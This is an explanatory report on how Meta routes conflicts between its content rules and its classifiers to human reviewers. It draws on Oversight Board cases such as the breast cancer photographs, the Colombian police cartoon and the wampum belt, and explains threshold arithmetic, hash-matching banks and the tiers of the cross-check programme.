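# How platforms send conflicts between content rules and classifiers to human reviewers

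## How platforms combine written rules, classifiers and human reviewers

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay on an online platform and who may see them. Users of Facebook and Instagram create billions of pieces of content a day, too many for people to review without software. The largest platforms therefore write rules, train software to apply most of them, and use human reviewers for some of the cases the software gets wrong or cannot settle. The written policy consists of the published and internal rules and their exceptions. The software consists largely of classifiers, which are models trained on past examples to score how likely a post is to break a given rule. A classifier applies a pattern learned from earlier decisions rather than the rule itself, so its results sometimes differ from what the rule requires.

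Most public information about what happens then is about Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta created the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board publishes its findings and much of what Meta tells it. Other platforms may route posts differently.

### From upload to final decision

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a process in which one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system uses the prediction to decide whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to human review. The prediction is a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which the system acts or sends the post to a reviewer. The company can change this threshold quickly, without retraining any model.

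Meta needs fewer steps to handle near-copies of material it has already found violating, because its system matches them to the earlier material and acts. This works well for memes but less well when a small edit changes the meaning. Meta gives the example of a misleading health headline that becomes accurate after two small word changes, even though the image looks almost identical.

Meta ranks posts awaiting human review by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is that the post breaks a rule. User reports also feed into this system, but a person does not review every reported post. If the software can analyse the post, it decides by itself whether to act. Meta defends this by saying that reviewers who worked mainly from user reports spent too much time on trivial or clearly harmless posts.

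The first person to see the post is an at-scale reviewer, usually a contractor, who applies simplified rules to large volumes of posts. The case can then be escalated, which means passed to someone with more context, expertise or authority. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of suspected bullying, which often depends on the relationship between two people, so it goes to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge and then, if necessary, to the Global Operations or Content Policy teams.

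Facebook's *Policy Advisory Opinion Request* (2021) made the upper tiers of review public. In it, the company asked the Oversight Board for advice on cross-check, its programme of extra human review before enforcement on selected accounts and posts. Under the scheme Facebook introduced in 2020, contract reviewers took the cases with the lowest risk of a damaging mistake, a markets team with regional expertise took the medium-risk cases, and an Early Response team with deeper policy knowledge joined in on the riskiest. In rare instances, company leadership decided. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* (2022) adds that local public policy, communications and legal staff could give their views before a case went to the top level, which ordinary posts almost never reach.

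Users can appeal to Meta if it removes their post or leaves up a post they reported. They can then appeal to the Oversight Board, which takes up only selected cases. According to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta must implement its rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations about the rules. Often, Meta reverses its decision after the Board asks about a post, and the Board records the error in a short "summary" decision.

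Software is taking over more of this process. Meta says AI already did half of its content review in June 2026, and that share is due to grow by the end of the year (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reserves some decisions for people, including final rulings on appeals over disabled accounts.

### Three kinds of conflict

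A policy-classifier conflict occurs when a classifier's decision differs from what the written policy, correctly applied, requires. Sometimes the classifier flags content the policy allows. In February 2026, an Instagram user posted a video about medications she had taken during pregnancy and about receiving fentanyl in a clinical setting during labour. Meta's *Prescription Drugs in Pregnancy and Childbirth* (2026) reports that automation detected the video, a human reviewed it, and Meta removed it under a rule against admitting to personal use of high-risk drugs. Meta also gave her a strike and temporarily limited her account. She appealed, but another human review upheld the removal. The policy permits people to describe taking prescription drugs, provided that only adults can see the post and Meta does not recommend it. Meta acknowledged the mistake after the Board raised the case.

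That was a false positive, also called over-enforcement, which means action against a post that the written policy allows. Posts that fall under an exception seem especially prone to it, because they usually have every surface feature of a violation. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) deals with five such posts, among them a Greek podcast clip in which a drag queen uses a slur about herself and a Hindi video about a 19th-century Dalit revolutionary. Meta's policy allows self-referential or empowering use of slurs, but Meta had removed all five posts. It restored them when the Board asked. It was still assessing whether appeals that invoke an exception could get priority for human review.

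The opposite error is a false negative, or under-enforcement, in which the platform fails to act on a post that its policy forbids. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People*, a 2026 decision, concerns two posts from May 2025 that used monkey emojis to refer to Black people, which Meta's rules prohibit as a dehumanising comparison. The classifier labelled one post, a Brazilian video about football, as non-violating. It could not confidently identify the language of the other, an English comment on an Irish video, and the system took no action. Twelve people reported the video and 62 reported the comment, but neither post went to a human reviewer at that stage. Human reviewers saw both posts on appeal and also left them up. A routing fault had sent the Brazilian post to someone who did not read Portuguese. Meta told the Board that it had since fixed the fault, and that large language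 models now give a second opinion on some enforcement decisions. However, those models concentrate on posts already flagged for removal, so they mostly guard against wrongful removals.

Applying a policy as written can also defeat its purpose. In April 2022, when Sri Lanka had run out of foreign currency and its hospitals were short of medicine, a medical trade union there asked on Facebook for donations of drugs. Meta prohibits requests for pharmaceutical drugs and says the rule is meant to encourage safety. A classifier that flagged this post would have applied the rule correctly, and a more accurate classifier would only have flagged such posts more reliably.

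Only someone with authority over the rule could fix the problem. The Oversight Board's *Sri Lanka pharmaceuticals* (2023) describes how Meta staff monitoring the crisis found the post, which was escalated twice before it reached the Content Policy team. Meta then issued a "spirit of the policy" allowance, which permits content when applying a rule strictly would work against its aim. At-scale reviewers applied the allowance to all similar appeals for Sri Lanka. It was meant to last two weeks, but Meta extended it several times and it ended on 10 November 2022. Meta said it had weighed the shortage against the danger of people exchanging harmful drugs. The Board agreed with the result but objected to the method, because users could not know the exception existed and Meta seemed to have no clear criteria for granting or ending such exceptions.

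### Rules that only specialists may apply

Only Meta's internal teams can issue an allowance like the Sri Lankan one, and the first tier of review also can't apply much of the rulebook. An escalation-only policy is a rule or exception that only specialised teams may apply, because it needs context. Meta marks these policies in its public standards as requiring additional information. Classifiers and at-scale reviewers therefore can't enforce some rules or grant some exceptions, even when a post clearly falls under them.

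In September 2024 a user posted a video in which an AI imitation of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário urged people to download a gambling game. The voice did not match the lips, and the link led to a different game. The Oversight Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* records over 600,000 views and more than 50 user reports. Neither the initial report nor the appeal in the case was prioritized for human review. An at-scale reviewer who opened the post could not have removed it for impersonating a celebrity, because Meta enforced the rule against fake personas only on escalation, though the rule against misleading links also covered the post. Meta had disabled the paid version for breaking its advertising rules, but this did not trigger a review of the underlying post.

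Meta applied the rule only on escalation because someone has to check that the celebrity did not really endorse the product, and reviewers in different regions might disagree about what counts as a fake persona. The Board answered that many fakes carry obvious signs, and that real celebrities tend to have other protection against wrongful removal, through cross-check or a personal contact at Meta. The Board's argument seems stronger than Meta's for crude fakes, but it weakens as fakes improve. *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025), Meta's reply that August, reports that the rule still applied only on escalation while engineers worked on face-matching tools for reviewers.

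The restriction may also affect the classifiers, which, as Meta explains, learn from reviewers' decisions. If most of those decisions come from people who are not allowed to apply an exception, the classifiers learn the policy without that exception.

### The arithmetic of scale

When the Oversight Board began studying cross-check in late 2021, Meta told it that the company was making about 100 million enforcement attempts on content every day. The Board pointed out that even at 99% accuracy, Meta would make a million mistakes a day. The 99% was an illustration rather than a measured rate, and the million would include both wrongful enforcement and failures to enforce. At 99.9% accuracy, Meta would make 100,000 mistakes a day.

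Nothing marks which decisions are wrong, so people would have to recheck all 100 million to find every error. At an assumed 400 decisions per person per day, that would take 250,000 reviewers, and Meta says it has thousands. Fewer still have the full rulebook. At the time of the Board's inquiry, cross-check sent them about 0.01% of the content Meta had identified for enforcement. If that share applies to the 100 million attempts, they would receive 10,000 posts a day. The actual number may be lower, because Facebook had put the whole of cross-check at several thousand jobs a day.

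Better software does not eliminate the problem either. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta's November 2026 claim that its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when acting against content that broke its rules. At that rate, the AI systems would still make 870,000 mistakes where humans would make a million.

What a company can do quickly is move its thresholds, and invented numbers show what that costs. Imagine a platform with 10 million posts a day and a single rule, which 230,000 of the posts break. The classifier gives each post a score between 0 and 1:

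- 100,000 posts score above 0.95, of which 3,000 are in fact allowed.
- 60,000 score between 0.85 and 0.95, of which 12,000 are allowed.
- 140,000 score between 0.60 and 0.85, of which 84,000 are allowed.
- The other 9.7 million score below 0.60, and 29,000 violations hide among them.

The platform removes everything above one threshold automatically, sends the band below it to reviewers, and leaves the rest alone.

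| Setting | Automatic removals | False positives among them | Posts sent to reviewers | Violations left up unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove above 0.95, review 0.60 to 0.95 | 100,000 | 3,000 | 200,000 | 29,000 |
| Remove above 0.85, review 0.60 to 0.85 | 160,000 | 15,000 | 140,000 | 29,000 |
| Remove above 0.95, review 0.85 to 0.95 | 100,000 | 3,000 | 60,000 | 85,000 |

If each reviewer makes 400 decisions a day, the top row requires 500 reviewers. Lowering the removal threshold to 0.85 cuts that to 350 but adds 12,000 wrongful removals a day. Keeping the strict removal threshold and narrowing the review band instead cuts it to 150 but leaves another 56,000 violations up. The table also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they err on one post in twenty, the top row omits 10,000 human mistakes, more than three times the number of automatic ones. That would not mean reviewers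 are less accurate than the classifier, since they get the posts it is least sure about.

In January 2025, Meta changed when its filters remove content. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promising to tune the filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content". For less severe violations, Meta would also wait for a user report before acting. These changes should produce fewer false positives and more false negatives. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* describes a case consistent with this. In November 2025, a user posted a claim that Jewish people blackmail politicians and the media. Another user reported the post, but Meta left it up until the Board intervened. One post is little evidence of how error rates changed, though, and Meta had not yet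 shared the data from its new accuracy measurements when the Board wrote.

### Four design choices

Review systems differ in what triggers escalation, which can be a mid-range classifier score, a user report or monitoring by staff. The Sri Lankan appeal reached Meta's policy team without any user reports because employees were monitoring the crisis. Users reported the Ronaldo video more than 50 times, but it was not escalated until the Board selected it.

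Platforms also differ in whose posts get extra review. A platform can rank all flagged posts by risk, regardless of who wrote them, or it can guarantee review to a list of accounts. Cross-check does both. When there are too few reviewers to cover everyone, guaranteeing review to some accounts leaves fewer reviewers for the rest.

The interim default determines whether a post stays up, is hidden or is removed while it waits for review. The childbirth video was down while its author appealed, whereas the monkey emojis stayed up. The default matters because, as Meta told the Board, most views come while a post is fresh. A correct decision a week later may affect almost nobody. Some queues also have a time-out, after which an unreviewed case leaves the queue and a preset outcome applies without human review.

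Platforms must also choose what each reviewer may decide. An at-scale reviewer can decide whether a post breaks a simplified rule. The Early Response team can apply exceptions, and the Content Policy team was able to suspend a prohibition for a whole country. Companies judge whether review is worthwhile by the overturn rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer reverses the earlier decision. But this rate also depends on the reviewer's powers. A reviewer who isn't allowed to apply an exception will uphold removals that the exception forbids, which lowers the overturn rate and makes the earlier decisions look more accurate than they were.

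## Posts removed by automation although the rules allowed them

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink image on Instagram for "Pink October", a breast cancer awareness campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, with Portuguese labels such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples. Facebook, as Meta was then called, removed the post automatically, although its written policy allowed it. The company noticed the mistake only when the Oversight Board asked about it.

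### The breast cancer photographs

According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Facebook's nudity rule prohibited uncovered female nipples but made an exception for health-related situations, and gave breast cancer awareness as an example. Instagram's own guidelines allowed photos of mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but did not mention breast cancer awareness. Facebook told the Board that its more detailed rules also applied on Instagram. The removal notice cited only the Instagram guidelines, so the user could not have learned from it that an exception covered the post.

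The classifier that removed the image correctly detected nudity in the photographs, but the rules allowed the post because of its purpose. The words "breast cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top left of the image, and Facebook's systems failed to recognise them. Facebook let this classifier delete posts by itself, so no reviewer saw the post before it was removed. The picture showed five uncovered nipples and probably scored well above the threshold for removal.

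The user appealed, but it is unclear whether a person reviewed the post even then. Facebook had less review capacity during the COVID-19 pandemic and had said that not every appeal would get human review. The Board selected the case on 1 December 2020, as Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* confirms. Facebook conceded the error only after that, and restored the post in early December, more than a month after the campaign had ended.

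Facebook then asked the Board to drop the case because nobody disagreed about the post anymore. It also argued that the Board should judge only the outcome, not whether software or a person had produced it. The Board rejected both arguments. If it had dropped the case, Facebook could have ended any inquiry by restoring the post in question. Judging only the outcome is reasonable for a single picture, but the method affects other people's pictures too, because a classifier that misses the Portuguese words once will probably miss them again.

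In January 2021 the Board recommended that Facebook get better at detecting text in images, tell users which rule they had broken and whether automation had enforced it, and offer human review to anyone appealing an automated nudity removal. It also wanted Facebook to continuously audit a representative sample of automated removals, and to publish the number of automated removals under each rule and the share that human reviewers reversed.

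Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that Instagram improved its detection of breast cancer context in text in July 2021. Between 25 February and 27 March 2023, the change helped send an additional 2,500 posts to human review that Meta would previously have removed. That is roughly 80 posts a day, which one reviewer making 400 decisions a day could check in under two hours. Meta does not say how many of these posts reviewers left up, so the share that it would have removed by mistake is unknown. Still, the fix was simple, because the software only had to find a sign that the exception might apply and pass the post to a person, who would decide whether it did.

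The Oversight Board recommended that Meta guarantee human review on appeal, but Meta declined after assessing whether this was feasible. The Board repeated the recommendation in *Breast Self Exam* (2024), a later case of wrongful removal. European Union law now requires human involvement in decisions on users' complaints.

### How one decision removes many copies

A classifier judges each post separately, whereas matching software reuses a single decision and so can repeat the same mistake across many posts. In September 2020, during protests in Colombia after a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon in a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with a caption that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Meta removed the comment in January 2022 because the cartoon matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank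 for criminal organisations. These banks store images that Meta has already judged.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) sets out how an image gets into such a bank and what happens next:

1. An at-scale reviewer judges that an image breaks a rule and is suitable for banking.
2. For banks under the policy on dangerous individuals and organisations, two reviewers must agree before the image goes in.
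3. Software converts the image into a hash, a string of data that identifies it, and stores the hash in a bank for a particular rule or part of a rule.
4. The software checks other images against the bank. Depending on the settings, it checks only new uploads or also searches posts already on the platform.
5. When it finds a match, it takes the action Meta has chosen for that bank. It may delete the post, put a warning screen over it, or leave it alone if the bank lists permitted images.

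Meta told the Board that a human reviewer had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake. If the two-reviewer rule worked as Meta described, a second person made the same mistake. The software then correctly found and removed copies of the banked image, so more accurate matching would have removed more copies of a lawful political cartoon.

Outsiders could hardly have discovered this. In a comment to the Board, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022) pointed out that Meta published little about its banks. Meta also takes part in a database of hashes that technology companies share to counter terrorism, and CDT could not tell whether Meta kept those hashes separate from its own. The cartoon was probably in an internal bank, but a similar mistake in a shared database could remove an image from several companies' platforms.

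### Why successful appeals did not lift the ban

Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon, and reviewers reversed 210 of them, or 98%. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the image's hash in the bank, so the software could remove the next copy and the user who posted it would have to appeal too.

Meta had a system that sent an alert when users won many appeals over a banked image, and the cartoon triggered one around the time Meta removed the user's comment. The alert went to an engineering team. A month later, when the Board raised the case, nobody had reviewed the image or removed it from the bank, and the Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people who could do so. Meta said some delay was normal but gave no date by which it would have acted.

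In the case that reached the Board, a reviewer had rejected the user's appeal but changed the ground for removal from the rule on dangerous organisations to the one on violence and incitement. Meta later said both grounds were wrong. Even this failed appeal was evidence against the bank entry, because the reviewer had dropped the original reason for the removal.

Appeals are a better signal of errors in matching than in ordinary classifier decisions. When a classifier removes 1,000 different posts, the people who appeal are likely to be those with the strongest cases, so their success rate is weak evidence about the rest. Copies of a cartoon share the same image, so a decision about one copy is usually relevant to the others, although a caption can change the meaning. A few appeals are therefore enough to justify checking the entry. Even if reviewers wrongly restored a forbidden image one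 time in five, the chance of ten such mistakes in a row would be about one in ten million, assuming the mistakes were independent. Reviewers share training and guidance, so the true chance would be higher, but Meta had 210 reversals rather than ten.

The Board asked Meta to reassess banked images when users often appealed their removal and won, set a time limit for removing mistaken entries, and publish the banks' error rates for each policy. Meta accepted the first request in part in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023. It expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a cluster of content after a small number of successful appeals so that reviewers can check it again. For some established banks, staff already removed items with many appeals within 48 hours. Meta could also move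 a wrongly banked image to an "ignore" bank, which protects future copies from removal.

A circuit breaker addresses the fault directly by stopping the removals without waiting for an engineer to read an alert. But Meta had no single team in charge of banking and said it would introduce the changes gradually, bank by bank. It refused to publish the error rates, arguing that figures for individual banks would mislead because a later step may correct an earlier error. That is a fair point about totals, but in this case the later step corrected 210 posts while the earlier error continued. Meta also barred the Board from disclosing how many copies it had removed in all, saying the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching, so the 215 appeals give only a minimum for the number of removals.

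### When reviewers repeat the error

Human review before removal would probably have kept the breast cancer post up, since its title stated its purpose, but such review does not always help. In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture on Facebook of a wampum belt, a traditional work of woven shells. The belt was about the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Kamloops, Canada. The belt's title, "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", quoted a slogan used to justify such schools, and the artist wrote that the sole purpose was to raise awareness. Meta's hate speech policy allowed people to quote hate speech in order to condemn it.

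The Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* explains that one classifier flagged the post with low confidence and another predicted that many people would see it, so the system sent it to a reviewer rather than removing it automatically. The reviewer removed it as hate speech, and a second reviewer agreed when the artist appealed. After the Board selected the case, Meta restored the post and called the removal an "enforcement error", but could not explain why the error had happened twice.

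Both reviewers worked in the Asia-Pacific region, and the Board thought they might have known little about the history. Meta answered that they did not need to know it, because the artist's own text made the purpose clear. If so, reading the whole post would have been enough, but the Board suspected that reviewers lacked the time or training to do that. They were also instructed to lean towards removal when the intent behind hateful words was unclear.

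The second reviewer did not know that the artist had disputed the first decision. Meta withheld this because it believed that knowing about the dispute would bias the review. The worry is reasonable, since a reviewer who knows a colleague's verdict may follow it. But a reviewer who knows that the artist objects may also look harder for an exception. The Board asked Meta to test which effect is stronger.

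The case also casts doubt on the two-reviewer safeguard for matching banks. If each reviewer wrongly condemns one permitted image in 20, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly condemn only one in 400. But two people who have the same instructions, only a few seconds to decide and little familiarity with a place may well make the same mistake, and the second check then prevents far fewer errors than it would if their errors were independent.

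### Conflicts that nobody records

In each of these cases, Meta's enforcement system removed a post that its policy allowed, but the company did not treat the conflict as one to escalate. Such conflicts are not obvious when they happen. Facebook's software gave the breast cancer image a high nudity score and had no record of the exception, so there was no apparent dispute. The match with a banked cartoon looked even more certain. After the wampum belt appeal, Meta's records showed two reviewers in agreement.

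Sending posts to human reviewers when a classifier's confidence is low is useful, but it misses errors made with high confidence. A classifier can make such errors particularly when a post falls under an exception to the rules. Finding them takes information from outside the classifier, such as an appeal, a random audit or a second signal like the words on an image.

Meta's reviewers marked posts as violating or non-violating without giving reasons. When they left a post up, they did not have to record whether it was harmless or qualified for an exception. Meta told the Oversight Board that it therefore could not automatically collect posts that benefited from exceptions, and that someone would have to assemble a sample by hand. Meta measured the overall accuracy of its hate speech enforcement but could not tell how often it mistook condemnation of hate speech for hate speech. The Board warned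 that a system with good average accuracy could still perform badly on such posts.

The audit that the Board proposed after the breast cancer case matters more than its small place in the list of recommendations suggests. Appeals can't correct a removal that the user doesn't dispute, and they fail if the next reviewer repeats the error. A random sample of removals, checked carefully by people who know the exceptions, would include posts that nobody disputed.

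### The case for removing posts automatically

Some material does most of its harm before a reviewer could reach it. In its breast cancer decision, the Board accepted that platforms may need automation to remove child abuse images and intimate images shared without consent, because the harm is immediate and irreparable. Matching also spares reviewers from looking at each new copy of an image that may distress them, and victims from having to find and report every copy.

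Leaving a post up can also do harm. The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) concerns an AI-made sexualised image of an Indian woman on Instagram. A user reported it as pornography, and Meta closed the report after 48 hours without anyone reviewing it. An appeal also closed automatically. Once the Board took the case, Meta removed the post and added the image to a matching bank so that its software could find and delete further copies. The mistaken decision about the cartoon was applied to copies in the same way, but here the decision was correct.

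The strength of this defence depends on the rule. Facebook told the Board that its ban on nudity helped keep abuse images and non-consensual pictures off its platforms. The Board replied that separate rules already prohibited both, without the exceptions that apply to consensual adult nudity, and that Facebook should use those rules when it needed to act quickly. Using separate rules would be tidier, but it may be hard for software to determine from a photograph whether an adult consented to its publication. Facebook would then have to choose between hiding some harmless pictures and leaving some abusive ones up while a person checks. The Board allowed fast removal in such cases but insisted on appeals and audits afterwards.

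The need for speed is a much weaker reason for removing the cartoon before human review. Only three people had viewed the comment in the 16 months before its removal, and nobody had reported it. Even if it had broken the rules, waiting for a reviewer would have done almost no harm. The wampum belt post had over 4,000 views by the time it was removed, so its reach was a real concern. Meta could use the same predictions of reach to decide which old matches can wait for review.

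### What better detection has changed by 2026

Reading text in images solved a specific technical problem, but people who publish health information still report wrongful removals. In its November 2026 open letter campaign, *SIGN OUR OPEN LETTER TO META*, the British charity Breast Cancer Now complains that Meta restricts or deletes even simple illustrations of breast cancer signs. That autumn, the Oversight Board published a decision about an educational video on the anatomy of the vulva that Meta had removed from Instagram. Meta restored the video behind a warning screen after the Board asked.

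The campaign group CensHERship surveyed nearly 200 people and organisations working in women's health, and 96% reported some restriction of their content. 김 (2026), in *'임신·자궁'이 민감한 단어?*, relays the findings from the BBC, along with the case of a seller of pregnancy pillows whose Instagram advertisement Meta removed. Meta staff told the seller that the word "pregnancy" was the problem, and it took ten months of discussions to lift the restriction. The 96% is not an error rate, because people who have had trouble are more likely to answer such a survey, and "restriction" covered warning screens and reduced reach as well as removal. Meta told the BBC that it allows women's health content and is consulting organisations in the field to improve its systems.

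Meta has also removed graphic content that its rules allowed. The Oversight Board's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026) covers four cases from August and September 2025, including a nursing lesson on skin wounds and a Ukrainian news report about a soldier whose throat had been cut. Meta admitted that all four removals were wrong only after the Board selected the cases. The Board did not report whether software or a person made the first decision. Three of the posts did not meet the rule's own definition of prohibited gore, and the fourth needed only a warning screen and an age limit. For videos that do meet the definition, Meta considers an awareness-raising purpose only if the post is escalated.

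The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* describes the same pattern with two videos from the January 2026 crackdown on protests in Iran. One user posted footage from a Tehran hospital, and another posted footage from morgues in Mashhad, partly to help people find missing relatives. Both put a warning in the caption. After the Board intervened, Meta restored the videos for adults and acknowledged that the captions showed an intent to raise awareness.

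Language models can read a caption and an image together, which should help with cases like these, and Meta now uses them for much of its review. Meta's claim that they make fewer errors than people is about the average, so it does not show whether they handle exceptions better, for the reason the Board gave in the wampum belt case.

Some automated mistakes would happen even if a model understood every post perfectly, because the system making them reacts to behaviour. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta first blamed unusually high activity. The next day, Meta said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and had wrongly taken the account down.

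Around the same time, Meta wrongly applied its fraud rules to the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) wrote in a statement on 20 October that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the No Kings error and that the Lula case should have gone to expert reviewers. By then Brazil's electoral court had ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally. Meta told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours.

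## How Meta's cross-check programme routed flagged posts

Cross-check is the best documented of Meta's systems for preventing mistaken removals. It delays action on selected posts while another person reviews them. It can stop Meta from wrongly removing a post, but it does not look for violations that Meta has missed.

Most public information about how cross-check worked comes from Facebook's October 2021 request to the Oversight Board and the Board's December 2022 opinion. Meta was rebuilding the programme during those 14 months, so many of the figures hold only for a particular date.

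### Lists, queues and tiers, 2013 to 2021

Facebook says cross-check began in 2013. Teams at the company compiled lists of accounts whose posts they thought were especially risky to remove by mistake. They considered the type of account (an elected official, a journalist, a major business partner, a human rights organisation), its number of followers and its subject matter. When the company's systems flagged something from a listed account, it joined a queue for review. Until 2020, reviewers generally took cases in order of arrival, so they would review suspected spam from Monday before a suspected death threat from Tuesday.

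In July 2018 the British broadcaster Channel 4 described the programme in a documentary. Bickert (2018), in *Working to Keep Facebook Safe*, replied for the company that cross-check gave some pages and profiles "a second layer of review" but protected nobody from removal. The list included the pages of Channel 4 and the BBC. It also included an American civil rights activist, because Facebook might otherwise have deleted his posts about the hate speech he received. Facebook had also cross-checked Britain First, a far-right group, but still removed its pages that March for repeated violations. Posts generally stayed up while they waited for the second review, which Bickert did not mention.

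Facebook told some listed users when it had flagged their posts and gave them between 12 and 48 hours to delete them, which it called "self-remediation". Users who did so avoided a strike, a penalty that leads to posting restrictions as strikes accumulate. Facebook still removed high-severity violations immediately. It ended self-remediation in May 2021 because of what it called "equity and legitimacy concerns".

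By then Facebook had also stopped reviewing cases in the order they arrived. From 2020 it assigned most cases to one of three tiers of review, from contractors up to the Early Response Team, based on the sensitivity of the account and the severity of the suspected violation and of the planned penalty. Within each tier, reviewers took the most serious suspected violations first.

The lists had few controls. Until September 2020, most employees could add an account. After that, anyone could propose an account, but only a designated group could add it. Meta told the Oversight Board that even then, one employee could make the decision and nobody had to check it.

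On 1 October 2021 the cross-check lists contained about 550,000 users and other entities, such as pages and groups. The Oversight Board gave a figure of more than 660,000 for 16 October in its call for public comments. Meta's only explanation is that the number changes as staff add and remove names. A 20% rise in 15 days seems large for that, and Meta may have changed what it counted.

In 2021 Meta divided cross-check into two routes. Early Response Secondary Review (ERSR), which Meta renamed Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024, kept the lists and guaranteed extra review to everyone on them. The new route, General Secondary Review (GSR), used an algorithm to select posts regardless of who posted them. Posts from some users were eligible in 2021, and posts from all users were eligible by early 2022. Most cross-check reviews already came through GSR in October 2021.

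### Technical corrections

Before using either route, Meta's software checked every post it was about to act on for a "technical correction", with no reviewer involved. A technical correction is an automatic exception that stops the company from enforcing a particular rule against a particular account. It overrides almost any decision by a classifier or a reviewer under that rule, but all other rules still apply to the account.

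In its 2023 reply to the Board's recommendations, Meta gave the example of reputable publishers that post so often that the spam classifier flags them. Sending each of those posts to a human reviewer would waste time, because Meta already knows that the classifier is wrong about these publishers and will keep making the same mistake. The "ignore" banks for permitted images work on the same principle. The danger is that such an exception also lets through real spam from a publisher's account, for example if someone has hijacked it.

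Meta told the Board that it applied about a thousand technical corrections a day, mostly for spam, inauthentic behaviour and impersonation. It later said that four were active on 21 September 2022. If each correction covers only one account, as Meta explained, four seem too few to block a thousand actions a day. Each of the four was probably a category covering many accounts, or the number had fallen sharply since the earlier briefing. Meta did not disclose how many accounts benefited.

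The technical corrections system dates from early 2022, but Meta had earlier used a similar practice called "allow-listing". Different teams could exempt the same account from different rules, so some accounts accumulated exemptions from a wide range of enforcement. Meta called this the inadvertent result of a decentralised system.

If no correction applied, the software checked whether the post qualified for ERSR or GSR. If it qualified for neither, Meta enforced its decision at once. Some formats, including reels and podcasts, were not eligible for cross-check. Neither ERSR nor GSR delayed removals requested by governments, because specialised teams handled those requests and could act immediately, even against a listed account.

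### The guaranteed route

Meta put accounts on ERSR lists by tagging them. It had tags for governments and civic figures, for people involved in significant world events, and for a broad group of media organisations, businesses, communities and creators, including advertisers. Other tags covered accounts that Meta had often penalised by mistake, accounts that posed a legal risk, and accounts whose content was already under review. Most tags expired after a year, but those for governments and civic figures had no default expiry date.

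Meta also considered the seniority of the executives who would have to deal with a mistake. If a wrongful removal was likely to reach the chief executive or chief operating officer, Meta tagged the account "extremely high severity". Facebook tried to treat public bodies within a country consistently, so that if it listed one national ministry, it would list them all.

A flagged post from a listed account could go through five reviews:

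1. A classifier or a human reviewer finds that the post breaks a rule.
2. A Market Team, made up of employees and contractors who know the region and its languages, looks at the post. It can clear the post but cannot remove it.
3. The Early Response Team reviews the post. This team can apply escalation-only policies and "spirit of the policy" allowances, and it can also let a post stay up because it is newsworthy. It is the first that can authorise removal.
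4. If the case is an extreme one, carries significant risk or divides the company's own staff, the Early Response Team reviews it again with policy specialists and local public policy, communications and legal staff.
5. On rare occasions, the company's global leadership decides.

If reviewers at any stage find that the post is allowed, the process ends and the post stays up. If the Market Team finds that it breaks a rule, the post only moves on to the next stage. This makes wrongly removing a permitted post much less likely than wrongly leaving up a forbidden one. Suppose that every reviewer is wrong 10% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. Only 1% of permitted posts would come down, because both the Market Team and the Early Response Team would have to be wrong. But 19% of forbidden posts would stay up, because a mistake by either team is enough. With a single reviewer who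 could remove posts, both error rates would be 10%.

Meta intended this imbalance. It told the Board that for cross-checked posts it generally considered preventing false positives more important than limiting views of violating content, because of "the perception of censorship". The real imbalance was probably smaller than in the example, because the two teams' mistakes were not independent. Members of the more powerful Early Response Team did not have to know the language or the region, and relied on the Market Team's translations and notes. If the Market Team missed a local insult or joke, the Early Response Team would probably miss it too.

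The post stayed fully visible while review was pending, and users could like and share it. In 2023, however, Meta said it already removed some extremely severe content during this period and reduced the visibility of some other content. These safeguards were either narrow or fairly recent, because intimate images that the footballer Neymar had posted without the other person's consent stayed online for more than a day.

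### The route that depended on spare capacity

GSR began with software called the cross-check ranker. Whenever a classifier or a reviewer found that a post broke a rule, the ranker estimated how much a mistake would matter and how likely one was. It used five factors:

- the sensitivity of the topic, including whether it was trending
- the severity of the planned penalty
- the probability that the decision was a false positive
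- the number of people the post was likely to reach
- the sensitivity of the account

If the ranker gave the post a high priority, Meta suspended its decision and put the post in a queue. Otherwise the decision took effect immediately.

Only one of the five factors measured whether the decision was likely to be wrong, and the Oversight Board found that the topic and the account carried the most weight. Account sensitivity came largely from the lists used for ERSR, so an ordinary user presumably scored low on it. A post about a quiet local dispute could therefore be very likely to be a false positive and still rank below a post about a national election that was less likely to be one.

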